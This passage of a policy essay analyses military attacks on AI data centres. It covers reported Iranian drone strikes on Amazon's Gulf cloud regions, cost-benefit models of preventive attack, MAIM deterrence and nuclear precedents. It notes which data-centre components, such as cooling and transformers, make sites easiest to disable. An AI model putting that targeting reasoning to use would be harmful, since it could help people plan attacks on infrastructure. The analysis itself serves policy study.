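- w is what a dollar of the rival's loss is worth to the attacker. It is 0 for a government that only wants to get richer. At 1, the attacker gains whenever the attack costs the rival more than it costs the attacker.
- K is the cost of replacing what the attack destroys.
- L is the value of the work the site does in a month.
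- m is the number of months the site stays out of service.
- s is the share of that work that the owner can move elsewhere.
- M is the cost of the weapons, including those that miss.
- R is the cost of retaliation and of other states' reactions.

Suppose an attacker launches 100 drones at $50,000 each. Defenders shoot most of them down, but the rest do $300 million of damage to a site and close it for six months. The site would have done $200 million of work a month. If none of that work can move elsewhere, the rival loses $1.5 billion. If 90% of it can move, the rival loses $420 million. With w at 0.5, the attacker gains if retaliation costs it less than $745 million in the first case, or $205 million in the second. In this invented example, the $5 million spent on drones hardly affects either result. Retaliation matters far more, and a government already under heavy bombardment may expect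 little additional retaliation.

### The strikes on Amazon

Iran was in that position in March 2026. The United States and Israel had attacked it on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces, and within two days it had damaged three data centres belonging to the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

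The status log that AWS (2026) keeps for customers suggests two separate attacks, although many accounts, including the one just cited, date all the damage to Sunday 1 March. At about 4:30 pm Gulf time that day, "objects" hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. A second Emirati site began to fail at about 10 the next morning, within minutes of the first errors in Bahrain, which Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) times at 05:56 UTC (9:56 am Gulf time). The log records when services failed rather than when the sites were hit, so the exact times of the strikes remain uncertain. Nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble, AWS confirmed that drones were responsible, according to The Stack.

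AWS divides its Emirati region into three availability zones, each with its own buildings, power and cooling. When the first zone went down, its storage service, S3, kept working because AWS had built it to survive the loss of one zone. After the second zone failed, customers could no longer reliably store or retrieve data, or start new servers anywhere in the region. Several large Emirati banks, the ride and delivery company Careem, and payment firms reported disruptions.

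AWS's estimates of the repair time in the Emirates grew as engineers learned more about the damage.

| Date in 2026 | What AWS expected |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours |
| 2 March | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | Data in one zone lost for good, no date for the rest |

By September AWS had restored only five services each in the Emirates and Bahrain, leaving more than 130 disrupted in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. In mid-November AWS still listed the region's services as disrupted, including Bedrock, which customers use to run AI models.

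AWS's Bahrain region fared worse. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported that drone activity disrupted it again in late March. On 1 April MongoDB, a database company that runs on AWS, recorded in its log *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that its Bahrain systems had stopped working. At about that time an Iranian strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, a telecommunications company that hosts AWS equipment, according to a Financial Times report cited in Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026). Bahrain's government confirmed a fire after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. AWS says the loss of a second zone in April took the whole region offline.

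In September AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in the first Emirati zone. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that most customers had already moved. Data is easy to copy, but copying only helps if it is done before the attack. The law can also be an obstacle. The Emirates generally requires domestic companies to keep certain data in the country, and it let some of them move data abroad only after the war had shown the danger.

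### Iran's claims and later threats

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because AWS handles work for the US military there. But AWS said the drone in Bahrain landed near the building, and the two direct hits were in the Emirates. Although Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates during the war, two direct hits on the same company's buildings, most of a day apart, are unlikely to be a coincidence. Iran probably did aim at Amazon, but its stated reason is harder to check.

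The US military uses AWS. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments and to identify targets in Iran. This work may not have run in the Gulf. An Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that the government keeps its sensitive work in American facilities, though contractors' data and other non-operational data might have been affected. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim, and the military effect of the strikes, if any, is unknown.

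On 31 March the Guards threatened 18 companies, saying that American technology firms helped to find targets for assassination. They said they would hit a company's facility for every further assassination in Iran, starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day. The full list in IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* includes Nvidia, Microsoft and G42, the Emirati AI company, but not Amazon, which Business Today names as one of the companies. MongoDB recorded the Bahrain outage about half an hour before the deadline, so either Iran didn't wait or an earlier attack had already taken the region down.

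Iran claimed another success on 21 July, when the Guards said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. Altawell (2026) reported in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* that nobody could independently verify the claim. Iranian media described the strike as retaliation for an American attack on the Darkhovin nuclear site, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026). The cloud region had been offline since April, so any strike may have destroyed data that engineers still hoped to save but can't have interrupted much computing.

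### Investors in the Gulf

The larger effect may be on data centres that companies haven't built yet. In April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the Emirates now expects to spread most of the campus over several locations (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times). Officials are also considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42, which leads the project, says work is going as planned. The first phase is expected to continue with some added protection.

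OpenAI had planned to take a fifth of the campus, or one gigawatt. In September people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that it still hadn't signed a lease. The newspaper put the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at $50 billion or more, so OpenAI's hesitation could cost the Emirates far more than the drone damage did. But the war may not be the only reason for the delay, and OpenAI told Reuters it was making good progress in the country.

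Other companies are going ahead with projects in the Gulf. Microsoft is building a 200-megawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, and it and Amazon said in August that they would still open sites in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. Doug Madory, an internet analyst, compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off." So far Iran has scared off some investors and led others to pay for better protection.

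### What makes a data centre easy to stop

AI data centres are large enough to show up in satellite images, so an attacker can find them without spying. An attacker can also shut down the chips without hitting them, by destroying cooling equipment, much of which stands outside or on the roof. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat and must shut down quickly if cooling fails. According to Kahn, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that losing part of its cooling can shut down a whole site. Generators and transformers are also exposed, and a replacement transformer can take years to arrive.

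In the Emirates, some of the damage came from the emergency response. Firefighters cut off the power, including the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on. Water used to fight the fires damaged more equipment.

Data center operators usually plan for accidents, which rarely strike several sites at once. If accidents independently disable each of three zones on 1% of days, at least two will be down on only about one day in 3,400. An attacker with a 50% chance of disabling each zone would disable at least two half the time. Backup zones in the same city therefore protect customers much better against accidents than against military attack.

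Spreading sites farther apart offers more protection. MongoDB told customers they might notice little or no effect if they had copies of their databases in other regions. But distance has drawbacks, especially for AI. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange results constantly, and Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* notes that moving them apart slows this exchange, so the same budget buys less training. The Emirates may end up with a campus that is harder to destroy but worse at training frontier models.

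Recovery time depends on what the attack destroys. New buildings and power connections take about two years, but the chip industry could replace lost chips fairly quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped more computing power than Colossus 2 has, so the owner of a wrecked site that size could replace its chips within months if other customers agreed to wait. If the chips survived, the owner could move them to any building with spare power. An attacker who wants a long outage therefore has good reason to target the electrical equipment, or to attack the chip supply as well so that the owner can't replace lost chips.

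### A banking app and a training run

When a regional cloud service fails, customers notice within minutes. A bank in Dubai needs its accounts available all day, and it may need servers nearby or within the country. Losing a training site would be less visible, since the public would notice only a late model release, or nothing at all.

Developers protect a training run by regularly saving its weights and progress in a file called a checkpoint. If the machines stop, the run can resume from the last checkpoint, as long as a copy survived and enough chips are free. Suppose a run needs 100 days on one cluster of chips, and an attack destroys the cluster at the end of day 60.

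| What the developer has left | Training ends on |
|---|---|
| Recent checkpoint, equal cluster | Day 100 |
| Recent checkpoint, cluster half the size | Day 140 |
| No checkpoint, cluster half the size | Day 260 |
| Recent checkpoint, no cluster until repairs finish in six months | Day 280 |

Storing a checkpoint at another site costs very little and saves four months in this example. Finding a second cluster is much more expensive. A large developer could take chips away from customers who use its existing models, which would protect its research but reduce its revenue. A smaller developer that rents a single site might have no other cluster to use. The Amazon strikes don't show how often this would happen, because they hit general cloud facilities, and there is no public sign that any of them was training a frontier model.

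### Helium from Ras Laffan

In the same war, an attack also cut off a major source of helium, which is used to make chips. Ras Laffan, an industrial city on the coast of Qatar, liquefies natural gas and extracts the small amount of helium in it. Before the war it supplied about a third of the world's helium, and South Korea bought roughly two-thirds of its imported helium from Qatar. Ras Laffan stopped production in March 2026, and by 9 March, when Kahn wrote, Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out. Either event alone would have stopped most exports. Published repair times for the plant differ, partly because restarting an intact gas unit takes weeks while rebuilding a wrecked one can take years.

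Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and detect leaks, and some of these uses have no good substitute. Helium is also hard to store for long because the liquid slowly boils away even in an insulated container. If chip production had fallen in proportion to helium supply, the world would have lost a third of its output and South Korea well over half.

Nothing like that seems to have happened. The Broadcom shipments are evidence here too, because a wafer spends about three months in a factory, so most of those chips probably entered production after Ras Laffan stopped. They also needed high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea. A collapse in Korean output would have shown up in AI chip shipments by the autumn, but a small loss might not have, especially if manufacturers saved their helium for expensive AI chips and made fewer of the cheaper chips.

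Recycling and stocks can give a country much more time to adapt to a lost supply. Suppose a country uses 100 units of helium a month and loses the 65 it used to get each month from Qatar. A stock of 90 units would cover the gap for about six weeks. If factories recycle enough to need 20 fewer units a month, and other suppliers sell the country 15 more, the gap falls to 30 units a month and the same stock lasts three months. In that time, buyers can sign new contracts and factories can install more recycling equipment.

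Chipmakers probably also kept much of their helium supply by outbidding other buyers. They use well under half of the world's helium, so the two-thirds that came from outside Qatar could cover their needs if other buyers used less. Helium, like gallium, is a tiny part of the cost of a chip, so a chipmaker could easily outbid a welding shop or a balloon seller. Spot prices rose steeply, but they are a poor measure of what chipmakers paid, because most helium is sold under private long-term contracts.

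Qatar's share of the helium market was a poor measure of how much losing its supply would harm chipmaking, because other suppliers could sell their helium to the highest bidder. Losing EUV machines or TSMC's packaging plants would do much more harm, because there is no second group of suppliers to buy from.

### Was AI the reason?

Iran gave several reasons for attacking Amazon or threatening other technology companies, including American military operations, assassinations and the attack on Darkhovin, but slowing American AI development was not among them. It likely also wanted to put economic pressure on the Gulf states and their American partners, and bank outages and nervous investors added to that pressure. The loss of Qatar's helium had even less to do with slowing AI. Ras Laffan matters to the world mainly for its gas, and chipmakers lost their helium as a side effect.

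The strikes make one part of the case for denial more credible. A state much weaker than the United States put an American company's data centres out of action for more than eight months with weapons it already had, and it gained from this without capturing anything. Other governments will have noticed this, but also that AWS moved most of its customers elsewhere and that the attacks didn't end the American campaign.

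But Iran was already at war, so it didn't have to decide whether damaging a data centre was worth starting a war. For a government at peace, R would include everything it might lose in a resulting war. We can't tell from either episode how such a government would choose, or how much an attack on a frontier training site would delay its owner. The absence of wars over compute so far is only weak evidence that there won't be one, because data centres big enough to be worth a war have existed for only a few years.

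## Preventive attack on a rival's AI programme

A government at peace would need a strong reason to attack a rival's data centres, and the most likely one is fear of what the rival will be able to do later. Political scientists developed the theory of preventive attacks to explain wars against rising powers, and it applies to AI with a few additions.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

Wars destroy wealth, so two states that know each other's strength should be able to agree on a division that leaves both better off than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is the commitment problem. A state that expects to grow stronger can promise its neighbour a fair share for ever, but no court will hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to demand more. The neighbour may therefore prefer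 to fight while its chances are still good.

Robert Powell worked out how large the change has to be in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Suppose a rising state and a declining state share an income every year. The best that peace can offer the declining state is all of this year's income and, from next year on, whatever the rising state couldn't take by force. War is unavoidable in the model if even that is worth less than fighting now:

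D > B − δ × R′

- D is what the declining state expects from a war today.
- B is the value of all the income the two states will ever share, if they stay at peace.
- R′ is what the rising state would expect from a war next year, when it is stronger.
- δ is what a dollar next year is worth today.

If R is what the rising state would expect from a war today, the same condition can be written as δ × R′ − R > B − (D + R). War therefore becomes unavoidable when the rising state's gain from waiting a year as power shifts (the left side) exceeds the wealth that a war would destroy (the right side).

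Suppose the income is $100 billion a year and δ is 0.9, so B is $1,000 billion, and a war would destroy a fifth of that. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning today, so D is $480 billion and R is $320 billion. If the rising state's chance doubles from 40% to 80% within a year, R′ is $640 billion, and peace is worth at most $424 billion to the declining state. That is less than D, so it attacks, although both states would be richer if they could trust each other. If the rising state's chance grows only to 60%, peace can be worth up to $568 billion to the declining state, and a deal is possible. A deal is also possible in every year if the rising state's chance climbs to 80% over four years, by ten points a year.

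People who expect AI progress to be sudden therefore worry more about preventive war than people who expect the same progress to take decades.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could solve the problem by convincing other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two obstacles. A penalty for breaking that promise, such as a damaged reputation or forfeited money, might seem heavy now but trivial once AI had made the country enormously rich. The people who made the promise may also leave office, or change their minds once they have the power to break it.

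A rival's uncertainty makes it easier to reassure. To fear conquest, it has to believe that AI can bring lasting dominance, that America is on the way to it, and that America would use it for conquest. If Beijing put those chances at 50%, 50% and 40%, it would see a 10% risk of being conquered. Reassurance about America's intentions that halved the 40% would cut the risk to 5%, which might be enough to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest suggest measures such as public pledges, tighter internal rules on how officials use the most powerful systems, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide a model's behaviour. Outsiders would find the last of these hard to check.

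### From fear to a decision

Powell's declining state fights a war that settles everything. A strike on an AI programme would settle much less, because the rival could repair the damage and continue. A rough calculation for the attacker is:

net gain from a preventive attack = L × t × q × s − (A + r × X)

- L is the harm the attacker would suffer if the rival pulled far ahead.
- t is the chance that this threat is real.
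- q is the chance that the attack works.
- s is the share of the harm that the resulting delay prevents.
- A is the cost of the attack itself.
- r is the chance of serious retaliation, and X is its cost.

Suppose L is 1,000 points, t is 50%, q is 60% and s is 40%. The expected benefit of attacking is 120 points. If the government loses 20 points by attacking and has a 10% chance of losing another 2,000 to retaliation, its expected loss from attacking is 220, so it should not attack. If it becomes certain that the threat is real, the benefit doubles to 240 and the attack looks barely worthwhile, even though the rival's programme hasn't changed.

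That makes mistakes about t dangerous, and they are easy to make. A government can overestimate what a training run will produce, or misread who controls the result. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

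The value of a delay depends on how far behind the attacker is. An eight-month delay would let a state eight months behind the leader catch up, but a state three years behind would have to attack repeatedly. The closer follower also has less to fear from the leader, however, and so less need to attack. That need could grow if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, because even a short lead might then be decisive.

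### What an attacker can find and break

AI's dependence on large, visible data centres raises the chance that an attack works. But an attacker cannot tell from above whether a site is training an office assistant or a system for breaking into military networks.

Spreading training over more sites reduces the delay an attack causes. If a developer has a year of training left, divided equally among four sites, and an attacker destroys two, the remaining training takes two years instead of one. With ten sites, losing two adds three months, and with fifty it adds two weeks. This assumes that the developer has saved its progress elsewhere and that the surviving sites can work together efficiently, which gets harder the farther apart they are.

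An attack on a rival's chips can postpone a model if it comes before training ends. After that, the developer can copy the model, so an attack can only limit how widely the copies run. An attack is therefore most effective during training, when evidence that the model is dangerous is weakest, and a government that waits for proof may wait too long.

Export controls are a slower, nonviolent alternative to an attack. They reduce the compute a rival can install over several years, and the government that imposes them can adjust or lift them, whereas it can't undo the bombing of a data centre. As long as Washington believes that controls will keep China behind, it has little reason to consider an attack. China has no equally good way to restrict American compute, apart from pressure on Taiwan or on the supply of rare earths, and the controls may themselves provoke China. Export controls therefore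 reduce the incentive to attack mainly for the country that is already ahead.

### The RAND framework

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) assesses how these pressures might apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four main variables of its framework in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025).

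Leaders have most reason to attack a rival's AI programme if they expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, the change to be fast, and the first state's lead to last. Powell's condition is a large and rapid shift in power, and this adds the expectation that the lead will last. If AI spreads slowly through factories and armies, as most technologies have, a state that falls behind has time to catch up.

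A preventive attack works only if it stops the attacker's decline relative to its rival, and damaging a building may not do that. Success depends on whether developing AGI requires a few huge data centres. If it does, the framework's remedy is to build dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres.

A preventive attack could result in anything from a failed cyber operation to a general war. To order one, a leader would have to believe that the conflict could be kept limited, because a war that destroyed the attacker's own country would bring about the outcome the attack was meant to prevent.

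A preventive attack is more attractive to a leader who expects war in five years anyway, because they compare fighting now with fighting later rather than with peace. Expecting the rival to make extreme demands once it is stronger has a similar effect.

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. This is plausible because leaders would have to hold all four dangerous beliefs at once. If each belief had a 30% chance of being held, and the beliefs were independent, the chance of all four would be below 1%. But the beliefs probably aren't independent. A leader who thinks AGI will transform war is also likely to think that a rival would exploit it, so the real chance could be several times higher.

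Both versions of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works, so it is less likely to doubt the threat from a rival's programme. It may also have better weapons and better defences against retaliation. On this view, the United States could become the attacker if it developed AGI first and China was about to do the same.

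Clark concludes that explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become is part of a government adviser's job, but that the leaders who are convinced are also the most likely to consider an attack.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they predict that great powers will sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If each side knows that the other would sabotage a rush to superintelligence, neither should attempt one.

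The sabotage could escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, tampering with a model so that it misbehaves, and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or the supply of chips. It adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and sabotage what the other is doing.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, as Cold War strategists described nuclear deterrence, and proposing ways to make it stable. A reader could accept either the forecast or the recommendation without the other.

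*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by IAPS researcher Oscar Delaney, splits the forecast into three steps and estimates the probability of each. The table gives his estimates, each of which assumes that the steps above it occur.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
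| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |
| All three | 25% |

These are one person's guesses, but they also imply a 17% chance that China acts and the United States doesn't back down. An arrangement that works in 25% of cases and leads to a confrontation between nuclear powers in 17% is a poor basis for peace, even if the guesses are off by a good deal. Delaney also points out that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has less hope of competing.

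The sharpest criticism comes from RAND's Michael Mazarr, who argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible because, without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. His argument is convincing for an attempt to cripple a whole industry, but less convincing for an attempt to spoil one training run at one or two sites, which might need only a few saboteurs or some well-placed malicious code.

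Mazarr's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows at what point an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. Each government would watch the other obsessively, and a misread signal could start a war. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which flights over NATO countries would be shot down, but it would probably send more if it knew that none would be. A vague threat can therefore make a rival more careful, but it doesn't remove the danger of a false alarm, which is greater when the response is attacking the other side's homeland than when it is shooting down one aircraft.

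Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first when the other could still retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. A state that reached superintelligence before it was sabotaged might also be able to block the sabotage, which gives states a reason to develop AI secretly and quickly.

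### Should data centres be easy to attack?

MAIM works only as long as AI programmes stay vulnerable. Delaney notes that its supporters should therefore want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and should not want the tightest possible cybersecurity. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence and cooperation over a race, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, which would be dangerously unstable.

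Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, by contrast, would make American AI hard to knock out, like a nuclear force that can "ride out" an attack with enough left to retaliate. The United States would also develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that losing the lead for a while wouldn't be a disaster. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's alternative is similar, but adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes.

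Resilience makes an attack less likely to work and shortens the delay it would cause, but it doesn't reduce what the weaker state fears. It may even increase that fear, because a leading state whose data centres are safe from attack has one less reason to stop. Vulnerability would be better if it persuaded the leading state to hold back, but there is little sign that it does. American companies have kept building very large, exposed sites, and none has publicly slowed its work for fear of Chinese sabotage. Resilience therefore looks safer, provided that the leading state also makes some effort to reassure its rival.

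Karl Mueller, who co-wrote *AGI Rideout*, had earlier sorted the ways to avert an attack into protecting the target, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Protection is expensive and has to be paid for in advance, and an attacker can strike whatever the defender left unprotected. It is also a poor deterrent against attacks that take few resources to attempt, as many cyberattacks do, because an attacker with a tiny chance of success loses little by failing.

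The threat of retaliation has different weaknesses as a deterrent. An American threat to bomb one Chinese data centre for every American one destroyed might not deter Beijing if China were losing the AI race, because it would lose less than it destroyed. The victim may also not know whom to punish. A substation fire or a corrupted training run might never be traced to the attacker, although no state could bomb a site in Tennessee anonymously. Mueller adds that the attacks easiest to hide will probably do the least damage.

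He also doubts that China would want to attack. It might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. An attack would interrupt that work.

### Nuclear weapons and the weaker state

In another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a state that loses the AI race can still protect itself with nuclear weapons. They allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even a poor country can make invasion unacceptably dangerous. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, yet the United States hasn't been able to force it to disarm. A country that grew ten times richer through AI would face the same problem with a nuclear-armed rival.

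To change this, AI would have to make possible either a surprise attack that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a defence that stopped all of them. Fearon considers both very unlikely. An attacker would need to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stocks at nearly the same time, using a plan that nobody could test. If a country has 300 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, there is still a 95% chance that at least one survives. Even at 99.9% per launcher, the chance is 26%.

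A perfect defence would have to stop decoys, missiles that change course, underwater drones and bombs that agents had already smuggled into the country. The weaker state could also respond to improved defences by building more weapons or hiding them better.

If Fearon is right, L is smaller, because a rival with superior AI still couldn't conquer a nuclear power. X is very large for anyone who attacks a nuclear-armed rival, so even a small chance of nuclear retaliation outweighs most gains. Better targeting could still help a state seize territory that its opponent won't risk a nuclear war over, and Fearon mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where it might matter. Efforts to protect nuclear forces from AI could also create new dangers, such as weapons that need no further orders after launch.

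Fearon argues that losing the AI race would not cost a state its sovereignty. The usual reply is that leaders act on what they believe. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that nuclear deterrence fails once leaders see losing the race as worse than war because they think it would cost them their sovereignty. This reply works only if leaders haven't accepted Fearon's reasoning, and Mueller considers that quite possible. He thinks leaders' expectations of AGI matter more to stability than how close AGI really is. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

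Leaders may also hesitate to take great risks when they can't tell how large or how near the danger is, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a study of preventive action. Mazarr reads the evidence as showing that Chinese experts so far see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. That is reassuring for now, but opinions in Beijing could change much faster than China's nuclear forces can.

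### What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved

No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI programme to keep the rival from pulling ahead. The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, which were also likely to cause a large shift in power and depended on buildings an enemy could bomb.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked an enemy's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do so if they had fought the target before, if the two states' foreign-policy interests were far apart, and if the target was highly autocratic. The United States and China meet all three conditions to some degree, the first because their armies fought each other in Korea. But the data cover a small number of programmes, many of them in countries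 much weaker than the attacker, so they are a better guide to which states feel threatened than to what one superpower would do to another.

The best-known strike came in June 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had built near Baghdad. The raid ended Iraq's most obvious route to plutonium, but it may have either delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years or brought one closer. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined programme based on enriched uranium. Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

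A country whose AI programme was attacked would probably respond differently from Iraq. Iraq could hide its new equipment in ordinary-looking buildings, but gigawatts of computing are hard to hide, so the country could instead spread the work over more sites or put it underground. It could probably also replace its chips much faster than Iraq could find another way to make nuclear material. As in Iraq, though, an attack can turn a half-hearted programme into a national priority, and much of today's AI development is still commercial.

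Sabotage has been less risky than bombing but hasn't caused long delays. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium-enriching centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and was soon enriching more uranium than before. A delay of a few months might matter more in AI, where the leaders are often only months ahead.

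In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Estimates of how long this delayed Iran's nuclear programme differed widely. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at one to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. The agency's inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Iran might have moved before the strikes.

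Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium is the closest parallel in nuclear history to a saved AI model. Most of the centrifuges' work had gone into it, and it was small enough to move by truck. Model weights would be even harder to eliminate because they can be copied, whereas Iran had only one stock of uranium to protect.

Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, partly because of its nuclear programme. They didn't trust whatever delay they had gained in 2025 to last. How much extra delay the second war brought depends largely on what happened to the enriched uranium, which bombs affect less than any other part of the programme. The consequences, including Iran's attacks across the Gulf, were much worse than in 2025.

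Iran harmed its attackers without nuclear weapons. A Chinese strike on American data centres, or an American strike on Chinese ones, would hit a state that could retaliate with hundreds of nuclear warheads. The states that attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026 could also roughly measure the danger, because the level of enrichment a bomb requires is well known, but there is no similar figure for AI.

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain why the missing measure matters. Powell's model takes the shift in power as given, but a state usually has to decide to arm. If its rival can see the preparations and the expected shift is big enough to justify a preventive war, the state should expect an attack and so not arm. Preventive wars therefore tend to happen when the rival can't be sure whether the state is arming, and some of them are mistakes. Their main example is the American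 invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is essentially a plan to keep the peace by making any bid for AI dominance visible to everyone, so that nobody attempts one. Data centres suit this plan because rivals can see them. Algorithms are a problem for it because a better training method can increase what a site produces without any change that a satellite could photograph. A government may therefore know exactly how many chips a rival has and still badly misjudge what its AI can do.

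The closest parallel to an attack between today's leading AI powers may be the strike on China's nuclear facilities that American officials seriously considered in 1963 and 1964, before China had tested a bomb. The United States had the aircraft to do it, China couldn't have hit American cities in return, and many officials expected a Chinese bomb to be a grave danger. President Lyndon Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. American leaders could wait because China would need many years to build missiles that could reach the United States. An American or Chinese leader who expected a rival's AI to become dominant within months would have far less time, but would also be attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

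## Whether arms races lead to war, and what drives the military AI race

A government that decides against attacking a rival's AI programme, as Johnson did with China's nuclear programme, can still try to stay ahead by building more. The build-up might deter the rival or frighten it into war.

### Deterrence and fear

The political scientist Robert Jervis described both possibilities in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor that will take whatever it safely can, so a state that fails to arm invites an attack. In his spiral model, the rival only wants to be safe. It sees new weapons across the border, can't be sure what they are for, and buys more of its own. Both states end up poorer and more afraid. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, because the steps one state takes to feel safer make the other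 feel less safe.

A government can't easily tell whether its rival is an aggressor or is frightened, since both kinds of state respond to new weapons by buying weapons. Hitler was an aggressor, and Britain and France armed too slowly against him. The years before 1914 look more like a spiral, in which frightened states armed in response to each other.

Jervis added in a 1978 article that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI software is often impossible to classify as offensive or defensive. For example, a model that finds flaws in code helps both the engineers who repair them and the attackers who exploit them.

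Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that states are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, whereas many scholars assume that states are always worse off as attacking gets easier. With a moderate advantage, states have to buy a lot of weapons to deter one another, and the wars that still happen are long and destructive. When attackers have a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. AI that helped attackers a little could therefore do more harm than AI that helped them a lot. But Trager's examples, from the Warring States of ancient China to the World Wars, come almost entirely from before nuclear weapons, and a quick war between nuclear powers could be the worst of all.

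### Richardson's equations

The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, described the spiral with two equations:

yearly change in x = k × y − a × x + g

yearly change in y = l × x − b × y + h

- x and y are the two states' levels of arms.
- k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms.
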